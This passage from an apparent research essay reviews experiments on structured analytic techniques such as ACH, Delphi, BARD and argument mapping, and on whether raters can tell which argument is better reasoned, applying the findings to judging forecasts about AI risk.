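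Across all 50 analysts, this repair cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging everyone's repaired probabilities then cut it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining two or three people. After the repair, the ACH and control groups differed by only about 0.01, which suggests that the ACH group's larger error came mainly from its inflated totals rather than from worse comparisons between the tribes.

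The 61% figure overstates how much the analysts knew, because the error fell by a comparable amount when the researchers repaired and averaged random numbers. Averaging enough random answers brings every tribe close to 25%, which is a fairly good answer to this problem. The analysts did have some real knowledge, since averaging more analysts' answers improved the ranking of the tribes, and averaging more random numbers did not. The gains came from arithmetic done after the analysts had finished, not from any change in their reasoning.

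### What the analysts wrote down

The experiment was small, and all the participants came from one organisation. It used a single artificial problem with precise, reliable figures, whereas real analysts have vague reports from sources who may be lying. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why ACH should work better on harder material, but that is a guess. The benchmark also assumes that the characteristics are independent, which the problem did not state. An analyst who thought that speaking one language made the man less likely to speak the other could reasonably have reached different probabilities.

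Most of the analysts trained in ACH did not follow it. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written work of the same 50 analysts. Of the 25 who had half a day of training, only 5 ranked the tribes by negative ratings alone, as ACH requires, and 19 combined the evidence for and against each tribe. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 16 drew up a matrix unprompted. The experiment therefore compared ACH as people use it after brief training with the habits of analysts, most of whom already did part of it.

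| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well items separate the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

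(Some totals are below 25 because the researchers could not assess everyone's notes.)

Someone grading these notes for process quality would probably prefer the ACH group's, which list more of the evidence, consider how useful it is and test the conclusion. But the groups were equal on the measure that matters to the person who has to act on the answer. The ACH notes were also weaker in ways that a grader might miss. Few of them used the base rates. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* promises an audit trail showing how the analyst reached a judgement, but in 9 of the 25 notes the final conclusion did not match the analyst's own matrix.

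### Earlier tests and a favourable review

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, published a test of ACH in 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) says the test found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls the results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. The 2004 account is safer to rely on because it is more detailed.

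Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own test with 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants considered three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or another crewman planted a device. They received 60 items of evidence in four batches. The first two batches favoured the ramming accident and the planted device, and the later ones included evidence against both.

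Participants gave more weight to evidence that agreed with their current beliefs. ACH reduced this bias, but only among people who had never worked as analysts. Dhami and colleagues note that the experienced participants were less biased to begin with, and that ACH did not seem to make people more willing to change their minds. The groups were tiny because the 24 participants were divided by both method and experience. Investigators never conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

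Coulthart, a researcher in intelligence studies, took a more favourable view of the early evidence. His dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviews a random sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies and finds "moderate to strong evidence" for three techniques, one of them ACH. In a 2017 article he called the evidence for ACH highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reply that this conclusion is unwarranted. The studies were small, some had no suitable comparison group, and almost none measured accuracy. In one, all nine groups of students used ACH, so there was no group to compare them with. Even the *Iowa* experiment found no benefit for people with experience as analysts.

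The reply is convincing on the evidence available in 2017. But the dissertation also reports that weighing the evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, which counts against ACH's scoring rule. A small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. If so, ACH may help by making people examine each item of evidence, but its instruction to count only the negative ratings may make the result worse. The tribe experiment is consistent with this, since ACH improved the ratings of the evidence but not the answers.

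### Later experiments

A defender of ACH could object that a problem with exact percentages doesn't need a matrix. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, addressed this objection by using vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence in each case was a background check describing one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants of varying reliability. Since the cases had no true answers, the researchers checked whether each participant's judgements were consistent with one another and with what that participant had said the terms meant.

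ACH gave no advantage on any of these checks. In both groups, the probabilities of the two possible answers summed to more than 1, and people changed their minds less than Bayes' rule required. The cases came in matching pairs, with the same evidence but the labels swapped. Participants' answers to matching cases differed by 22 percentage points on average with ACH and 18 without it. The gap between the groups was borderline statistically significant. In the ACH group, evidence that a participant considered no better than a coin toss still moved the scores about a third as much as perfectly reliable evidence. These participants were not analysts, however, and their introduction to ACH was a single slide.

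Karvetski and Mandel also summarise an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their answers became less coherent after they used it, and were no more accurate than the control group's. The averages of people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after. The participants also tended to treat two items that always occurred together as separate pieces of evidence. This error would matter in arguments about AI, where several reasons for alarm or reassurance may rest on the same assumption.

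Other researchers ran two further tests. In one, described in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), Whitesmith used a disguised version of the intelligence on Saddam Hussein's biological and nuclear weapons programmes as the test case. ACH had spread largely because of the intelligence failure over Iraq, but the version that Britain's intelligence community was then teaching reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

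Maegherman and colleagues tested ACH in 2020 with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and could choose further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other only read about cognitive biases. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and their estimates of his guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, so this too is mainly evidence about teaching ACH rather than following it exactly.

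Mandel later co-wrote a critical review of six experiments on ACH. The review concludes that the technique as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgement and may even harm it, though parts of it might help, and it advises agencies not to make ACH training or use compulsory. Mandel worked on three of the six experiments, so much of the case against ACH comes from one circle of researchers. But neither Whitesmith nor Maegherman's team found a benefit, and the *Iowa* experiment found one only for people with no experience as analysts. The evidence for harm is weaker. The larger errors in the tribe experiment could easily be due to chance, and a few hours of training may not show how well ACH works for someone who has practised it for months.

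## Other structured techniques and what they add

ACH's weak record is poor evidence against other techniques, because some of its faults are peculiar to it, such as telling analysts to count only the negative ratings. Structure clearly helps in some kinds of work. Checklists reduce errors in flying and surgery, as Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Individuals vs. BARD*, a test of reasoning software for analysts. But airlines and hospitals can learn which steps are worth listing by counting crashes and deaths. Designers of techniques for intelligence analysts rarely get such feedback and have to rely on experiments. Some experiments check whether people reach the right answer, while others have raters score the written reasoning, which can improve without the answers becoming more accurate.

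### Challenging the favoured view

In a key assumptions check, an analyst lists the assumptions behind a judgement and asks what supports each one and what would follow if it were false. This is meant to catch premises that everyone has accepted without noticing. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND study, describes a CIA paper that used the technique. Its writers identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, weighed the evidence on each, and looked for signs that an assumption had once been true but no longer was. The RAND researchers thought this made the paper more useful, but they did not check whether its judgements proved correct.

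A devil's advocate argues against the group's view whether or not she disagrees with it. This should counter groupthink, the preference for agreement that discourages people from voicing doubts. Artner and colleagues report academic findings that the technique does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already favoured. But Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, counts devil's advocacy among its three best-supported techniques and finds that conflict tends to improve analysis. Both accounts could be right if sincere disagreement helps more than acted disagreement. A group may feel that it has dealt with the objections once it has answered an advocate it knows is acting.

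In a premortem, members of a group imagine that their plan or judgement has already failed and write down why. This gives people permission to voice doubts and should reduce overconfidence. In scenario development, the group instead describes several possible futures in detail. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen.

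That is a fair defence of scenarios as a planning tool, but it does not help anyone who needs a probability. The unpacking effect, which inflated the analysts' totals in the tribe experiment, could also inflate a probability based on a premortem. Someone who thinks of ten ways people could lose control of AI has found ten things to guard against, but she should not raise her probability just because the list is long.

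### Argument mapping

An argument map is a tree diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections below it, each linked to the claim it supports or disputes. Drawing one should expose missing premises and unanswered objections. Korb and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz, which found that a one-semester university course using argument mapping improved critical-thinking scores by, at best, about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. If scores are normally distributed, an advantage that large would put the average student on such a course above about 73% of students on the others.

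This is a substantial gain, but it took months of practice, and the tests measured skill with arguments rather than the accuracy of judgements about the world. Some software for analysts uses a more detailed format, devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the general rule that connects the two. As with ACH, developers built the tools before the format had been tested. When Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues set out to test it in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, they noted that no controlled research had shown that it helped people to evaluate or communicate arguments.

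### Estimating in rounds

The Delphi technique collects judgements from a group whose members never meet. Each person answers alone and anonymously, sees the others' answers and often their reasons, and then answers again. A facilitator combines the results. Anonymity keeps senior or dogmatic members from dominating, and the second round lets people use information they lacked in the first.

Delphi has better evidence of accuracy than the techniques above. Korb and colleagues cite a 1991 review which found that Delphi groups generally did better than groups that discussed a question freely, and better than the average of their own first-round answers. The exchange between rounds therefore apparently improved on averaging alone. The evidence comes from short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, where researchers could check the answers.

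The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also works in rounds. Experts research a question and estimate privately, discuss their differences, and then estimate privately again. A facilitator averages the final answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. IDEA shares Delphi's most promising features, but open discussion could bring back some of the social pressure that Delphi keeps out, so Delphi's record supports IDEA only indirectly.

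### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Valtorta and colleagues applied to ACH, mainly helps prevent errors in combining evidence. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Desai and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Traffic alone causes a delay 90% of the time, rain alone causes one 60% of the time, and nothing else causes delays. If the two causes act independently, there is no delay only 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time when both are present.

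| Traffic | Rain | Probability of this combination | Chance of a delay | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32% | 96% | 30.7% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |
| No | Yes | 48% | 60% | 28.8% |
| No | No | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 66.7%, the overall probability of a delay. Cases with traffic make up 37.9 of those 66.7 points, so hearing of a delay should raise the probability of traffic from 40% to 57%. Hearing that it also rained should lower it to 52%, because rain already explains part of the delay. People often fail to make this second adjustment, which the software makes automatically.

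Cruz and colleagues tested a version of the BARD software for individuals. In a laboratory, 29 people used it to solve three problems about uncertain evidence, while 30 others had general advice on reasoning and a blank document. Independent raters gave points for correct answers and for explaining them. The software users earned 48% of the points and the others 32%, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. On the explicit questions alone, the figures were 48% and 20%, a difference of 1.62 standard deviations. The gain was larger for the answers than for the full reports, which suggests that the software did more than make the reasoning look better. However, the software group also trained for longer, 3.5 hours against 1.5.

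The full BARD system combines Bayesian networks with a version of Delphi. Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used it, and 58 people to work alone with ordinary office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods of calculating probabilities. The teams outscored the individuals by 1.6 standard deviations on the first problem, 2.2 on the second and 1.4 on the third. Overall, the teams earned 41% of the available points and the individuals 17%.

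These effects are very large, but the experiment compared teams with individuals, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from the software. Each team's facilitator was the member who scored highest on an entry quiz that included probability questions, and facilitators submitted about 80% of the final reports. Just over five members of each team took part in a typical week. If five members simply wrote separate reports and the team submitted the best one, its score would average about 1.2 standard deviations above an individual's, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that the team could tell which report was best. Selecting the best report could therefore account for much of the effect. The individuals also did poorly compared with the earlier experiment, where people working without the software earned 32%.

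About half the participants dropped out over the five weeks. Korb and colleagues argue that this probably did not favour BARD, because less capable people were more likely to leave, which would raise the individuals' average more than the teams'. An independent test of BARD and three rival systems lost so many volunteers that the data were useless, so IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, ended it early.

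A more serious limitation is that the problems supplied all the probabilities. The experiments show that the software helps people work out what given numbers imply, but the software can't check whether those numbers are right. Two people who disagree about whether AI developers will notice a dangerous flaw in time could enter their own probabilities, calculate correctly and still disagree.

### Flexible and rigid structure

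TRACE, another of the four systems in IARPA's programme, gives analysts prompts and tools without making them follow a fixed sequence. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018), in *User-Centered Design and Experimentation to Develop Effective Software for Evidence-Based Reasoning*, found that light structure worked better than rigid structure. In a later study, they recruited participants online, all US residents with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants reasoned better with TRACE than with a typical technique that prescribes the order of the steps, or with no aid.

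A flexible technique might work better because people can return to an earlier step when they learn something new. BARD allowed this too. But Stromer-Galley and colleagues measured the quality of reasoning, so their result doesn't show that TRACE's users would make more accurate judgements. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* also tested whether reasoning improved, using reports by professional analysts who worked in groups on an online platform.

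### Overcorrection and noise

In the main theoretical critique of these techniques, published in 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue that designers try to reduce a bias without checking how large it is or whether analysts have the opposite one. Suppose an analyst gives 90% to events that happen 75% of the time. A warning about overconfidence that brings her down to 80% cuts the error term in her expected Brier score from 0.0225 to 0.0025. If the events really happen 95% of the time, she was already underconfident, and the same warning raises the error from 0.0025 to 0.0225. This could happen in practice, since Mandel and Barnes have found underconfidence in real intelligence forecasts.

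Chang and colleagues also object to splitting a judgement into steps. Each step requires a further judgement, and people who see the same evidence may make it differently. They call this random variation noise and suspect that splitting a problem often increases it. If an analyst multiplies three probabilities, each typically wrong by about 20% of its value, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by about √3 × 20%, or 35%. If all three are 20% too high, the product will be 73% too high.

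Splitting the problem can still be worthwhile. The three-step estimate with independent errors is better than the analyst's direct guess if that guess would typically be wrong by 50%, but worse if it would typically be wrong by 25%. The critique is therefore a good reason to test each technique, but it does not show that splitting a judgement usually does harm.

Some evidence suggests that noise deserves more attention. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Mellers's team in a forecasting tournament, gave some forecasters training, put some in teams, and grouped the best performers together. The researchers hoped all three measures would reduce bias. According to Ville Satopää, quoted on the website Commoncog, only teamwork did so, but all three reduced noise. A measure can evidently improve accuracy for a reason its designers did not have in mind, so a plausible explanation of how it works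 is a poor substitute for testing it.

### The case for transparency

Defenders of structured techniques cite benefits that don't depend on better accuracy. Heuer and Pherson, in passages collected in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), argue that structure opens an analyst's thinking to review and criticism. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, adds that a written record lets an organisation revisit a judgement as events develop and learn from its mistakes. He thinks the techniques are worth using even if they improve accuracy only modestly.

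A visible error is easier to correct than a hidden one, and a record can show two people exactly where they disagree. But Gustafson also claims that structured techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, which is a claim about accuracy and needs separate evidence. Learning from mistakes also requires finding out which judgements were mistaken, and the outcome of an extinction forecast can't be known in time to improve the next one.

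Using a technique does not guarantee transparency either, as the mismatches between ACH matrices and conclusions showed. Artner and colleagues found that, in one of their samples, most of the intelligence papers that offered scenarios did not explain how the writers had arrived at those scenarios rather than others.

### What the agencies had checked

The RAND researchers interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods in 2014. None of the agencies they asked about routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the techniques improved the analysis. The agencies graded samples of their reports for quality but not for accuracy. Many analysts thought the techniques took too long. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used the techniques.

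Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence papers and found signs of a structured technique in 18. They judged those 18 clearly better than the rest at considering alternatives, somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements and at arguing logically, and no better at describing their sources.

The advantage in considering alternatives is almost automatic, because the most common technique was scenarios, and presenting several scenarios already means considering alternatives. The reviewers also knew which papers used a technique, and the writers who chose one may have been more careful anyway. The review did not assess accuracy. Artner and colleagues offered it as a pilot and recommended larger reviews and controlled experiments. A more recent RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), proposes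 combining structured techniques with forecasting methods that state explicit probabilities. This would at least give the agencies forecasts they could score on questions that resolve soon.

### Which features deserve credit

Evidence suggests that two features of these techniques improve accuracy. Short-term forecasts have improved when people estimated independently, saw one another's answers and then revised their own. Calculating what a set of probabilities implies, instead of judging it by feel, has improved answers to artificial problems. Someone assessing a forecast about AI can look for both features, and can redo the calculation if the forecaster has written down the numbers.

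The evidence for flexible prompts and argument maps is weaker, because the tests measured the quality of reasoning or general skill with arguments. Assumptions checks and premortems are supported mainly by their plausibility. Each targets a real error, but that does not show that it prevents the error without causing another. Devil's advocacy is more doubtful, since it can leave a group more confident in its original view. Listing the assumptions behind a forecast of human extinction is still useful, because critics can challenge each one, but the list gives little reason to think the forecast is accurate.

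## Can readers tell which argument is better reasoned?

Many tests of structured techniques measure success by having people rate the reasoning. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, for example, found that raters scored professional analysts' reports 1.37 standard deviations higher for reasoning when the analysts used an online platform instead of their usual tools. That is a very large gain if the raters could recognise good reasoning, but otherwise it shows only that they liked the platform's reports more. Judging forecasts about AI by their reasoning also depends on being able to recognise good reasoning.

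The platform was SWARM (Smartly-assembled Wiki-style Argument Marshalling), which a University of Melbourne team built for CREATE, the programme that also funded BARD and TRACE. IARPA (2017) announced CREATE as an effort to help analysts understand the evidence and assumptions behind their conclusions. Members of a SWARM team write separate analyses, comment on one another's and rate them from 0 to 100. The top-rated analysis becomes the draft of the team's report. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, SWARM improved the quality of analysis by more than one standard deviation in tests, and Melbourne's team was then the only one of the four to reach the programme's second phase. CREATE also produced hundreds of written arguments about problems with known answers, which researchers could use to test the raters.

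### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how much people agree when they rate the same argument. Counting how often they agree can be misleading. If two raters each mark 90% of arguments "good" at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), even if they read none of them.

The intraclass correlation avoids this problem by comparing the differences between reports with the disagreements about each one. Let V be the variance of the reports' underlying scores, meaning the averages they would get from a very large number of raters. Let D be the variance among different raters' scores for the same report. For the average of k raters,

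intraclass correlation = V / (V + D/k).

The result is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if their scores carry no information about which reports are better. If D is 1.9 times V, the reliability is .34 for a single rater and .61 for the average of three raters, because averaging partly cancels out their individual quirks. Researchers often call values below .40 poor, .40 to .59 fair, and .60 or more good.

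Criterion validity is how well a measure tracks something else it should track. Ratings of reasoning, for example, could be compared with the opinion of experienced evaluators or the correctness of the answer.

### Rating reports against the tradecraft standards

Marcoci and colleagues tested whether students could use a simplified version of the official rating scale for the US tradecraft standards. The simplified scale had eight criteria, each worth up to 3 points. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates rated 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students rating each report. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on how to rate a practice report, and then each rated a different report alone.

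The researchers combined the criteria in two ways. One added up the points. The other imposed minimum standards, so a report with poor logic got the lowest grade however good the rest of it was.

| | No practice | 45 minutes of joint practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, adding points | .29 | .61 |
| Reliability, minimum standards | 0 | .49 |
| Correlation with experienced evaluators, adding points | .29 | .61 |
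| Correlation with experienced evaluators, minimum standards | .26 | .51 |
| Average gap between two raters' totals, out of 24 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Practice seems to have helped a great deal, but the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the reliability of .29 runs from −.33 to .65, and the one for .61 runs from −.10 to .89. Estimates can fall below zero by chance. The figure of .61 is based on only ten reports, because some students did not turn up.

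The design also probably exaggerated the benefit. For the second experiment, the researchers chose the reports that had produced the least agreement in the first. Some of that disagreement must have been due to chance, so agreement should have risen on a second attempt even without practice. The students who practised together also went on to rate the same report. They may have agreed because they had settled on a common reading of the scale, which another group might not have shared.

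Both reliability figures are for the average of three raters. By the formula above, they imply a single-rater reliability of about .12 for an untrained student and .34 for one who had practised, both poor. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that nobody should assess a report alone. Van Gelder, a member of the SWARM team, describes a later study that also found poor reliability for single raters but reasonable reliability when three raters' ratings were combined.

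Practice made students more consistent in judging whether a report expressed uncertainty, considered alternatives, addressed implications and used visual material well. They still disagreed substantially about its sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgements. This is a serious weakness because sources and logic matter most in a dispute between two competent forecasters. A reader can see at a glance that a report has a paragraph on alternatives, but has to work through the argument to tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

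According to van Gelder, raters in the later study felt that the scale encouraged "box-ticking", in which a tired rater looks for superficial signs of quality. Adding up points makes this worse, because a report that scores 0 for logic and 3 for everything else still gets 21 points out of 24. The minimum-standards method prevents that, but someone has to choose the minimums.

The correlation of .61 with experienced evaluators' ratings is encouraging but hard to interpret. The evaluators belonged to the SWARM team, knew the problems well, and agreed closely with one another (an intraclass correlation of .79), but their ratings were still opinions about reasoning. With 13 reports, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .9.

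A judge that agrees with one panel of readers may not agree with another. Diya Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared an AI model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with the ratings of two human panels. The scores correlated .43 to .61 with three experts' ratings but only .03 to .07 with five crowdworkers' ratings, although each panel's combined ratings were reliable. The expert panel predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI model did. The study used summaries rather than arguments, but it shows that two groups can each be consistent while valuing different things.

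The Melbourne group later proposed the Reasoning Stress Test as an alternative to the official scale. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, the group's call for volunteers to compare the two methods, explains that raters using the new test look for particular types of flaw and give no credit for virtues. Raters should therefore have less work and fewer boxes to tick. However, an argument with no obvious flaws may still rest on a bad estimate.

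### Choosing between two arguments

Raters may find it easier to compare two arguments than to score one. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues tested this in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023), using problems that had known answers. Eighteen teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to solve the problems and explain their answers. The problems included logic puzzles, reading comprehension, working out where a photograph was taken and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. The teams produced 279 rationales, averaging 162 words.

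The researchers recruited 218 novices online and showed them a problem with two of the rationales for it. The novices had to choose which team had justified its answer better, without being told which answer was more accurate. Six experts did the same for nine of the 17 problems. All six had taught logic and had, or were completing, postgraduate degrees in logic or the psychology of reasoning.

When one answer was more accurate than the other, novices chose its rationale 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%. Part of that gap arose because the experts saw fewer problems. On matched comparisons from the nine problems both groups rated, the figures were 66% and 76%. Two novices agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons and two experts on 81%, where guessing would produce 50%. In *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (2022), an earlier analysis of the same data, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues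 found that the majority of the three novices who rated each pair of rationales favoured the more accurate answer 68% of the time, so a few novices together do somewhat better than one.

Across the nine problems, the share of comparisons that a rationale won correlated with the accuracy of its answer at .41 when experts chose and .34 when novices did. Raters who simply preferred longer rationales would also have tended to choose more accurate answers, because word count correlated with accuracy at .27. The experts probably noticed something beyond length, though their advantage over word count is modest. Based on the squared correlations, the experts' choices account for about 17% of the variation in accuracy and word count accounts for about 7%.

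The size of the team that wrote the rationale correlated .35 with accuracy, about as strongly as the novices' choices did, so someone who knew only the team's size could have predicted accuracy about as well as a novice who read the rationales.

### What a choice is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio makes these percentages easier to use. Suppose an expert compares arguments A and B and prefers A. On these problems, that happens 74.4% of the time when A has the more accurate answer and 25.6% of the time when B does. The likelihood ratio is

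0.744 / 0.256 ≈ 2.9.

If an expert chooses answer A, a reader who had thought the two answers equally likely to be the more accurate one should now give A a probability of 74%. A reader who had given A 20% should raise that to 42%. A novice's choice has a likelihood ratio of only 0.622 / 0.378, or about 1.6.

A second expert who also prefers A adds less evidence than the first. If the experts' errors were independent, their matching choices would be right about 8.4 times as often as wrong (2.9²). But the experts agreed 81% of the time. In the other 19%, exactly one was right, so each was right alone about 9.5% of the time. Both were therefore right about 65% of the time (74.4 − 9.5) and both wrong about 16% of the time (25.6 − 9.5), so their matching choices were right only about 4 times as often as wrong. This estimate is rough because the agreement figure includes pairs of equally accurate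 answers, but the experts seem to have shared many of their mistakes.

The average ratio also hides large differences between problems.

| Problem | Teams' answers that were correct | Novices chose the more accurate | Experts chose the more accurate | Experts' likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critiquing an argument | 78% | 87% | 96% | 24 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 94% | 98% | 93% | 13 |
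| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% | 12 |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% | 9 |
| Reading comprehension | 75% | 69% | 87% | 6.7 |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 74% | 86% | 6.1 |
| Logical principles | 61% | 60% | 72% | 2.6 |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 60% | 65% | 1.9 |
| Updating a probability | 7% | 52% | 44% | 0.8 |

An expert's preference is strong evidence about the answer to a syllogism but weak evidence about where someone took a photograph. On the probability problem, it is slight evidence for the answer the expert did not prefer. Anyone applying a ratio of 2.9 to a new question first has to decide which of these problems the question resembles.

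### The problem that 7% solved

The probability problem describes a game show with two groups of 100 people. In Group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in Group B, 60% do. A person drawn at random from all 200 says truthfully that they have no licence. How likely is it that the person belongs to Group A?

Marcoci and colleagues reprint two rationales for the probability that someone without a licence belongs to Group A. The shorter one counts the 80 people in Group A and the 40 in Group B who have no licence, and correctly concludes that the probability is 80/120, or 67%. The longer one defines its symbols, cites Bayes' theorem and arrives at 25%. Its arithmetic is correct, but 25% is the probability that someone *with* a licence belongs to Group A. A reader in a hurry could easily prefer the rationale with the theorem.

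The experts picked the more accurate side 44% of the time, two standard errors below chance, but they were not choosing at random. The ranking of rationales by one randomly chosen expert correlated .88 with the ranking based on both experts' choices, about the average for the nine problems. Some correlation is inevitable because the combined ranking includes the single expert's choices. But the experts seem to have been as consistent here as on the problems where they did well, so no one could have told from their agreement that they were wrong.

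Most of these comparisons were probably between two wrong answers. If the 7% means that one of the 15 rationales had the right answer, only 14 of the 105 possible pairs included it. In the rest, the more accurate rationale was the one with the answer closer to 67%. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and better evidence that they can't tell which of two flawed arguments is closer to the right answer.

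Whether raters choose the better answer depends on more than how hard the problem is. Only 17% of teams identified the source of a mystery document, but novices chose the more accurate side 74% of the time. Some answers are hard to find but easy to recognise, as when a team works out where a photograph was taken and links to a street view of the place. The number of sweets in a jar is hard to check from a written argument, and novices did no better than chance on it (51%). They did worse than chance (36%) on a second problem about critiquing an argument, although 86% of teams had solved it. With so few wrong answers, one or two persuasive but mistaken rationales could have produced that result.

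### From puzzles to AI risk

Parts of an argument about AI risk resemble the easy problems. A forecaster might say that AI will cause extinction only if three things happen, give them probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, and conclude that the risk is 10%. Anyone who multiplies the numbers will get 1% and see the mistake. Readers can also notice when a conclusion does not follow, or when a writer has answered a different question from the one asked. So they can probably reject some bad arguments about AI, and experts in reasoning should be better at this than novices.

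However, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly disagreed about things that readers can't check as they could check the location of a photograph, such as how likely developers are to lose control of an advanced system. Both groups' medians may also be some way from the probability that the best available evidence would support. If so, readers must judge which of two imperfect answers is closer to it, as in most comparisons on the game-show problem.

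The game-show problem contains a well-known trap, which a careful reader can avoid by counting people. Nobody has shown that arguments about AI contain a similar trap that would make experts systematically prefer the worse side. The game-show result is a reason to expect a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than 2.9, but it does not show that the ratio is below 1.

The easy problems may also make raters look better at judging reasoning than they are. Most of the problems included everything needed to solve them, so a logic teacher could solve a syllogism herself and then choose the rationale that agreed with her. She would be recognising the right answer, which nobody can do for extinction by 2100. Novices spent a median of 9 seconds on each choice and experts 14, though they had usually read the rationales before. Someone comparing two long arguments about AI would presumably spend much longer,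 and might do better or become more attached to an early impression.

Other studies suggest how well readers judge arguments when the answer is less accessible. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asked three people to rate how comprehensively language models had reasoned about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The raters largely agreed, but their ratings were almost unrelated to whether the model had correctly predicted the court's decision (a correlation of .08 across 60 ratings). That sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship, and an argument can be comprehensive without being sound. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, barely more than chance.

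*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. People judged disputed factual claims after AI systems had argued both sides, and they were right 70.1% of the time. Debate led to more accurate judgements than hearing from a single AI adviser. Rebuttals may help readers find flaws they would miss in one polished argument. But these claims also had known answers, and people may have used what they already knew.

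Marcoci and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from features of the text. The model's predictions tracked accuracy better than word count did on new rationales for problems it had been trained on, but at best roughly matched word count on new problems. The textual signs of good reasoning apparently varied from one problem to another, so those that work for logic puzzles may not work for forecasts about AI.

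A syllogism contains all the information needed to solve it, so nobody gets it wrong for lack of a decisive fact. Analysts who were unaware of the doubts about Curve Ball did lack such a fact. Someone forecasting AI risk may also lack one, such as the results of a company's unpublished safety tests or what governments will do in the 2040s. Readers who lack the same facts will not notice what is missing, however carefully they compare the arguments.

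## Do well-explained forecasts turn out more accurate?

Forecasting tournaments are a better test than syllogisms of the third premise, that good reasoning yields more accurate judgements, because readers can't work out the answer to a forecast for themselves. In these tournaments, thousands of people have given probabilities for real events, written a short rationale for each, and later received a score.

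*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55,463 rationales with the accuracy of the forecasts they accompanied. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project wrote the rationales between 2011 and 2015, for yes-or-no questions about world politics. The researchers used only the first rationale each person wrote on a question in a season, and only if it had at least ten words. The full data include a lot of filler, such as the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times.

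### Sixty patterns of reasoning

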